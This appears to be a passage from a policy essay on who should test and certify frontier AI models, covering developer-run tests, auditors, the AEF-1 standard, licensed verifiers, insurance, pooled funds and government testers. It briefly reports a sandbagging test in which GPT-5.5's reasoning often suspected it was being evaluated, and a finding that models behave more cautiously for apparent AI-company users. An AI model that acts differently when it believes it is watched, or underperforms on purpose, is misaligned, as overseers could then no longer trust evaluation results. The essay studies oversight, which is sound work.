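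The 50 unseen questions could reveal a large distortion but not a small one. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems should get 12 or 13 of them right, but its score could easily fall anywhere from 7 to 18 by chance. If o3 had depended entirely on seeing the answers, its score on the unseen questions would have fallen to almost nothing. If access to the answers had raised its score from 20 to 25 per cent, 50 questions would probably not have shown it.

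Epoch AI now publishes a list of its donors with dates and amounts, including $70,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. The list lets readers judge a conflict of interest for themselves, but it does not change who owns the original questions.

### The case for letting developers write tests

Despite these conflicts, outsiders could not easily replace developers' own tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations* that AI companies have much of the expertise needed to write good tests and can do the work more cheaply. Companies also have access to unfinished models, so they can look for problems while there is still time to change the training. If a serious danger seems close and no good test for it exists, Thurnherr and her colleagues would give the job to whoever can do it fastest. They want government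 to play a larger part where preventing the harm matters most and neither companies nor the evaluators who depend on them have the right incentives.

Developers can also see information that isn't in a score. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform deliberately. The model answered almost everything correctly, which would have been reassuring by itself. But OpenAI had also given Apollo the model's written reasoning, and in 52 per cent of samples that reasoning contained signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested.

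A developer can make its results easier to believe by announcing its scoring rules before running a test. If the choice of rules affects the result, it can also publish the result under each reasonable alternative, as METR did. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim a test supports, which tools the model had, how many attempts it was allowed and how the evaluators looked for cheating. Following this advice for its own tests would leave a developer less room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

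A developer that uses an automated grader should have people re-mark a sample of answers and report the grader's errors separately for its own model and for others, since GPT-5's overall accuracy of 97 per cent hid a strong bias. Where a program can check an answer directly, as with computer code, the developer does not need a language model to grade it. Otherwise, a panel of graders is usually better than one. Pombal et al. found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference without reducing accuracy, though some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including different families.

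Gorbett and colleagues propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a developer asks two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share at least one mistake. On three sets of questions, between 8 and 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false. The check could prove an error rate of only 2 to 11 per cent, because it misses wrong answers that don't contradict each other.

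An outsider can also keep a set of questions secret and run the test itself, as Epoch planned to do. This keeps the developer from seeing the answers, but the developer can still inflate its score if it can take the test repeatedly. Suppose it submits 20 versions of a model to a 50-question test, and each version can really solve 25 per cent of such problems. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best will be about 36 per cent on average.

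## Ways to appoint and pay those who certify AI

Secret questions and honest scoring make a test harder to exploit, but someone still has to choose and pay the people who run it. Legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed five main arrangements. The table shows each in its usual form.

| Certifier | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who may publish | Who bears the cost of a wrong verdict |
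|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under independence rules | The developer | The developer, or the auditor's donors | The auditor, often after the developer's redactions | Mostly the public |
| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a government list | The developer | Depends on the law | Mostly the public, especially if the certificate blocks lawsuits |
| Insurer | The developer, if the insurer agrees | The developer, through its premium | Usually nobody | The insurer up to a limit, then the public |
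| Evaluator on assignment | A fund or clearinghouse | Developers jointly, through a levy | Depends on the scheme's rules | Mostly the public |
| Government tester | The government | Taxpayers | The government | The public |

Only an insurer would normally have to compensate the victims of an AI system that it wrongly judged safe. The other certifiers would lose their reputation, licence or future work, and only if someone traced the mistake to them.

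### Auditors whom developers hire

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how private auditors could use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and protects them from theft.

An audit is less reliable if the auditor saw little, so Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on it. At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for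 frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

These levels would make sparse disclosure less misleading. In the earlier example of a developer with ten training runs, a clean result from one run lowered the chance of a serious problem only from 50 to 47 per cent. Clean results from nine of the ten would lower it to 9 per cent. In both cases the auditor could truthfully report finding nothing, and an assurance level would help readers tell the two apart. But a level describes only the audit, and a developer could easily advertise an AAL-2 audit as if it were a safety grade.

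Brundage and his co-authors would protect auditors' independence by making them disclose financial ties and by requiring a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. The strongest safeguard is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. In the inflation condition, such a body would raise both the chance of exposure and the resulting loss. It would probably have to repeat some tests itself, as the re-checkers in Gujarat did, because an auditor's files may not show what the auditor avoided looking for.

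The plan also includes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. These may be less effective than intended, since a developer can sound out several auditors before signing a contract. Requiring auditors to publish every approach they receive would address this more directly.

The governor of Illinois has signed SB 315, which makes audits compulsory, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the Illinois law's terms. Developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. State officials can read the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary published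 by the developer.

The legal right to information is an improvement on the embedded pilots, because an auditor does not have to write a favorable report to get it. But the developer still chooses next year's auditor. The law also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and industry groups have objected that comprehensive standards for AI auditing do not yet exist.

Miles Brundage and his co-authors argue that companies already show confidential material to accountants and security testers under controlled terms, and that with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the expertise themselves. Customers may also help keep auditors honest. Brundage, who founded the non-profit AVERI to promote these audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses may demand audits of the models they buy. A business that wants a reliable product has good reason to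 ignore a lenient auditor, at least for faults that would show up in ordinary use.

### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Under AEF-1, a developer must have no organisational or financial control over its evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. In its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the Forum also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with frontier developers and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

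In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the forum's members are independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the project responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then argued that the standard has serious gaps.

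The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about whether they recently left one or have an offer from one. During METR's November review of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to that question. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

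AEF-1 bars an evaluator from being controlled by the developer it is evaluating, but not by that developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the assessment. Such a conflict would tempt an evaluator to be too harsh. Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1 for letting donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for not addressing evaluators' fear of losing future access.

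AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover many cases that its specific questions miss. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which suggests that METR told readers about them anyway. A ban on everyone with ties to the industry would also exclude many of the people who can do the work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team.

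Still, questions about recent employment and job offers would be easy to add and would not exclude anyone. Future access is a harder problem, because an evaluator that discloses its dependence on a developer remains just as dependent. A legal right of access, as in Illinois, would reduce that dependence more than a longer checklist would.

Close ties between evaluators also make shared errors more likely, because people with similar training tend to use similar methods. Krywko reports that Transluce found models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user seemed to be, and tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Several evaluators who test a model from inside its developer's offices could therefore all get the same flattering result. In its letter, the forum asks developers to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.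 This would help only if the organisations use different methods.

### Licensed verifiers who compete for developers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning. Legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private regulators are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to keep improving their methods.

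Competition improves oversight only if the government can tell an efficient regulator from a lax one. For frequent harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots, the government could compare the records of each regulator's clients. Disasters are too rare for that comparison, so a regulator that let its client's risk of disaster rise tenfold could look as good as its rivals for years, and it would probably be cheaper.

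In American bills, these private regulators are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One, SB 813, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the other, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered auditors from doing certain audits. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade group opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

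Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five IVOs, and Virginia is studying the idea. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A developer that hires one may pay it market rates, but the payment may not depend on the verdict. The agency must account for conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports in its procedures for suspending an IVO.

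These rules address the most blatant way to buy a favorable verdict, but developers can still choose the most lenient IVO. The rules also do little about sparse disclosure. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about any company.

The first version of SB 813 went much further in rewarding certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee warned that immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to bear their own losses. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

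Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $5 billion in court. Its expected cost is then $50 million a year. A safety measure that costs $15 million a year would halve the risk, and so cut that expected cost by $25 million.

| Effect of a certificate in court | Expected legal cost without the measure | Saving from the measure | Does the measure pay for itself? |
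|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |
| Cuts the expected cost by a fifth | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Complete defence | Nothing | Nothing | No |

If certification gave the developer a complete defence, it would take the measure only if its certifier insisted. The certificate would also save the developer up to $50 million a year in expected legal costs, however little anyone could learn from it about safety. Such a certificate would be a regulatory licence, and it would put certifiers under the most pressure when the public most depended on them.

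The version that became law is closer to the middle row. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Certification under Connecticut's pilot can similarly help a company in court but doesn't protect it completely.

Supporters answer that a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the reward as a trusted signal and "legal clarity", and stresses that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate. Supporters think a developer that takes every precaution a strict verifier demands deserves some protection from lawsuits. The argument works if verifiers are strict and the government withdraws the licences of those that are not. But Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify. A state with five verifiers, for example, may hesitate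 to close one because there are few alternatives, just as investors could not easily abandon a rating agency when there were only three.

The standard can also fail to cover what matters, and even an honest verifier can do little about that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

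### Insurers with their own capital at risk

The Institute for Law and AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has reason to investigate, charge riskier developers more and insist on precautions. It loses money on a bad judgment even if the mistake was honest and nobody finds out how it happened, whereas a rating agency lost money on a false AAA rating only if investors worked out that it had been careless or dishonest.

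An insurer may also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. In another article, the Institute for Law and AI compares this with an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. One homeowner gets only a small part of the benefit of work that protects the whole street, but the insurer gets much more because it would pay for damage to all the houses. An insurer of several AI developers could likewise profit from safety research they all used.

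Even if every insurer estimated risk honestly, developers could still choose the one with the lowest estimate, much as issuers chose the agency with the highest rating. Insurers usually learn to allow for this, because those that win business by charging too little soon have to pay claims. But an insurer that covers only rare disasters may pay no claims for decades, while its managers collect bonuses on premiums that are far too low.

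Very large losses weaken the argument further. Suppose a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year would cost $1 trillion, and the insurer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $10 million a year, because it cannot pay out more than it has. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer. If the precaution cost $50 million a year, the insurer would not ask for it.

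Correlated losses can bankrupt an insurer even if it can afford each claim. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion covers five developers, each with a 2 per cent chance a year of a $10 billion claim. If the claims are independent, the chance of three or more in one year, enough to bankrupt the insurer, is about 1 in 13,000. If all five developers rely on the same flawed safeguard and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 50. An insurer that underestimated the correlation would repeat the rating agencies' mistake with mortgage CDOs.

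Merrill Lynch and Citigroup kept CDOs on their own books and wrote off tens of billions of dollars in the 2008 crisis, so having money at stake did not stop them from misjudging the risk. Putting certifiers' own capital at risk strongly discourages them from inflating ratings, but it does much less to prevent errors that everyone in a market shares.

Insurers seem wary of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large the losses are, which they need to set prices. It proposes a national database of AI incidents and a government backstop for correlated catastrophes that private insurers could not absorb. A backstop would keep the market open, but taxpayers would bear the losses that insurers are worst at judging. Unless the government charged riskier developers more for the backstop,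 neither developers nor insurers would have much reason to prevent those losses.

Catastrophe bonds could bring in more money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors would put up the money in advance, and a separate legal entity would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay investors a regular return, and they would lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. This removes the danger that the insurer cannot pay, up to the size of the bond. The public could also learn about the risk from the bond's market price, whereas insurance premiums are usually private. However, investors would need someone to estimate the chance of disaster, and if the developer hired that person, investors would be in the same position as the buyers of mortgage securities.

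Oxford Law Blogs (2025) considers making developers share responsibility for one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other, as many large American law firms do, and share tools for making models safer. Each developer would have the expertise and the motive to watch its rivals. But they could all make the same mistake, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them all.

The best argument for insurance is that it can be useful without covering every harm. An insurer with $10 billion at stake has more reason to be careful than an auditor who could lose only a contract, and precautions against ordinary accidents may also prevent some disasters. Insurance therefore looks most promising for harms that happen often enough for insurers to price and are small enough for them to pay for.

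### Evaluators on assignment from a common fund

If a common fund pays assessors, their next contract no longer depends on giving a developer a favourable verdict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period so that they did not become too attached to one.

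The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with funding from an industry fee. Anthropic has also suggested pooled or government funding, in a policy framework quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis. Under that framework, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about how the developer treated them.

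The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this approach, and much of its design would also work for AI. A fund could assign evaluators at random from those with the right skills and pay them enough to do the work properly. It could have a second team repeat a sample of tests on the same version of a model, or re-grade a sample of transcripts. It could also reward accuracy, for example by asking evaluators to predict how often a model will misbehave after its release and checking their predictions a few months later.

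Other features of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, and a second team could check an auditor's report by measuring a plant's emissions again. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe in this way. There are also so few qualified evaluators that random assignment might mean choosing between two or three organisations that all know each other. As in Gujarat, honest reports may change little unless a regulator acts on them.

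In the clearinghouse proposal, developers would opt in, so a company that disliked its auditor could leave and stop paying its fee. In a fund with five equal contributors, one departure would remove a fifth of the budget, and the fund's managers might assign more lenient evaluators to prevent it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but evaluators would also need a right of access, since even with guaranteed pay they can do little if the developer won't let them see the model.

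A fund would leave developers little room to shop for lenient evaluators, because they would not choose who evaluates them. But it might make shared errors worse. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to approve a set of evaluation methods, and if all evaluators used the same methods, they would all miss the same problems. The fund could reduce this risk by sometimes asking two teams to answer the same question with different methods.

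Koivula and Tlaie point out that the current alternatives are worse. Many evaluators are so small that they depend on a single company's contracts, and donations are unpredictable. A steady income would also let evaluators train more staff, which may be as valuable as the independence it gives them.

### Government testers

Governments can test models themselves. A public tester needs no fees from developers, and a law could give it access that no private evaluator can demand. It may also have information about weapons or cyberattacks that a government would not share with a private firm. Insurance Journal (2026) suggests that wider testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help regulators enforce existing laws.

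A public certifier would struggle to hire experts because developers can pay them far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the US Commerce Department's existing structures cannot provide the resources and recruits it needs. The paper proposes a national laboratory that could compete with companies for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. That would ease the shortage, but the laboratory would still depend on the government for its budget.

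Political pressure is harder to remove. The Next Web reports that the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into running the US testing centre. The reported reason was Burns's connection to Anthropic, which the administration was then fighting. A tester who saw this may find it safer to be hard on companies the government dislikes and easy on those it favours.

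The pressure can also work without any threat. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that companies that want government business learn to anticipate what officials prefer. If officials judge how a model behaves, its developer may train it to suit them. Even if the tester then reported its results truthfully, the public would learn how well the model pleased the administration rather than how safe it was.

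A federally controlled clearinghouse would face some of the same pressure when it chose auditors. The Federation of American Scientists proposes its clearinghouse partly in response to recent Supreme Court decisions that, in its view, have made federal agencies less independent. Private auditors would do the testing, but whoever controlled the assignments could still favour some companies over others.

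Officials may also be too strict. The public would blame them for a disaster caused by a model they had approved, but would rarely notice the benefits lost by wrongly delaying one. Rating agencies faced a similar imbalance after the Dodd–Frank Act made them easier to sue, and they gave more false warnings of default.

Governments could check one another, since no single administration controls them all. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, describes an international network of such bodies that has completed its first guidance on best practice. Common methods make it easier to compare results and to notice when one country's verdict differs from the others. They also make it more likely that every institute will overlook the same fault, so it would help if members designed some of their tests separately.
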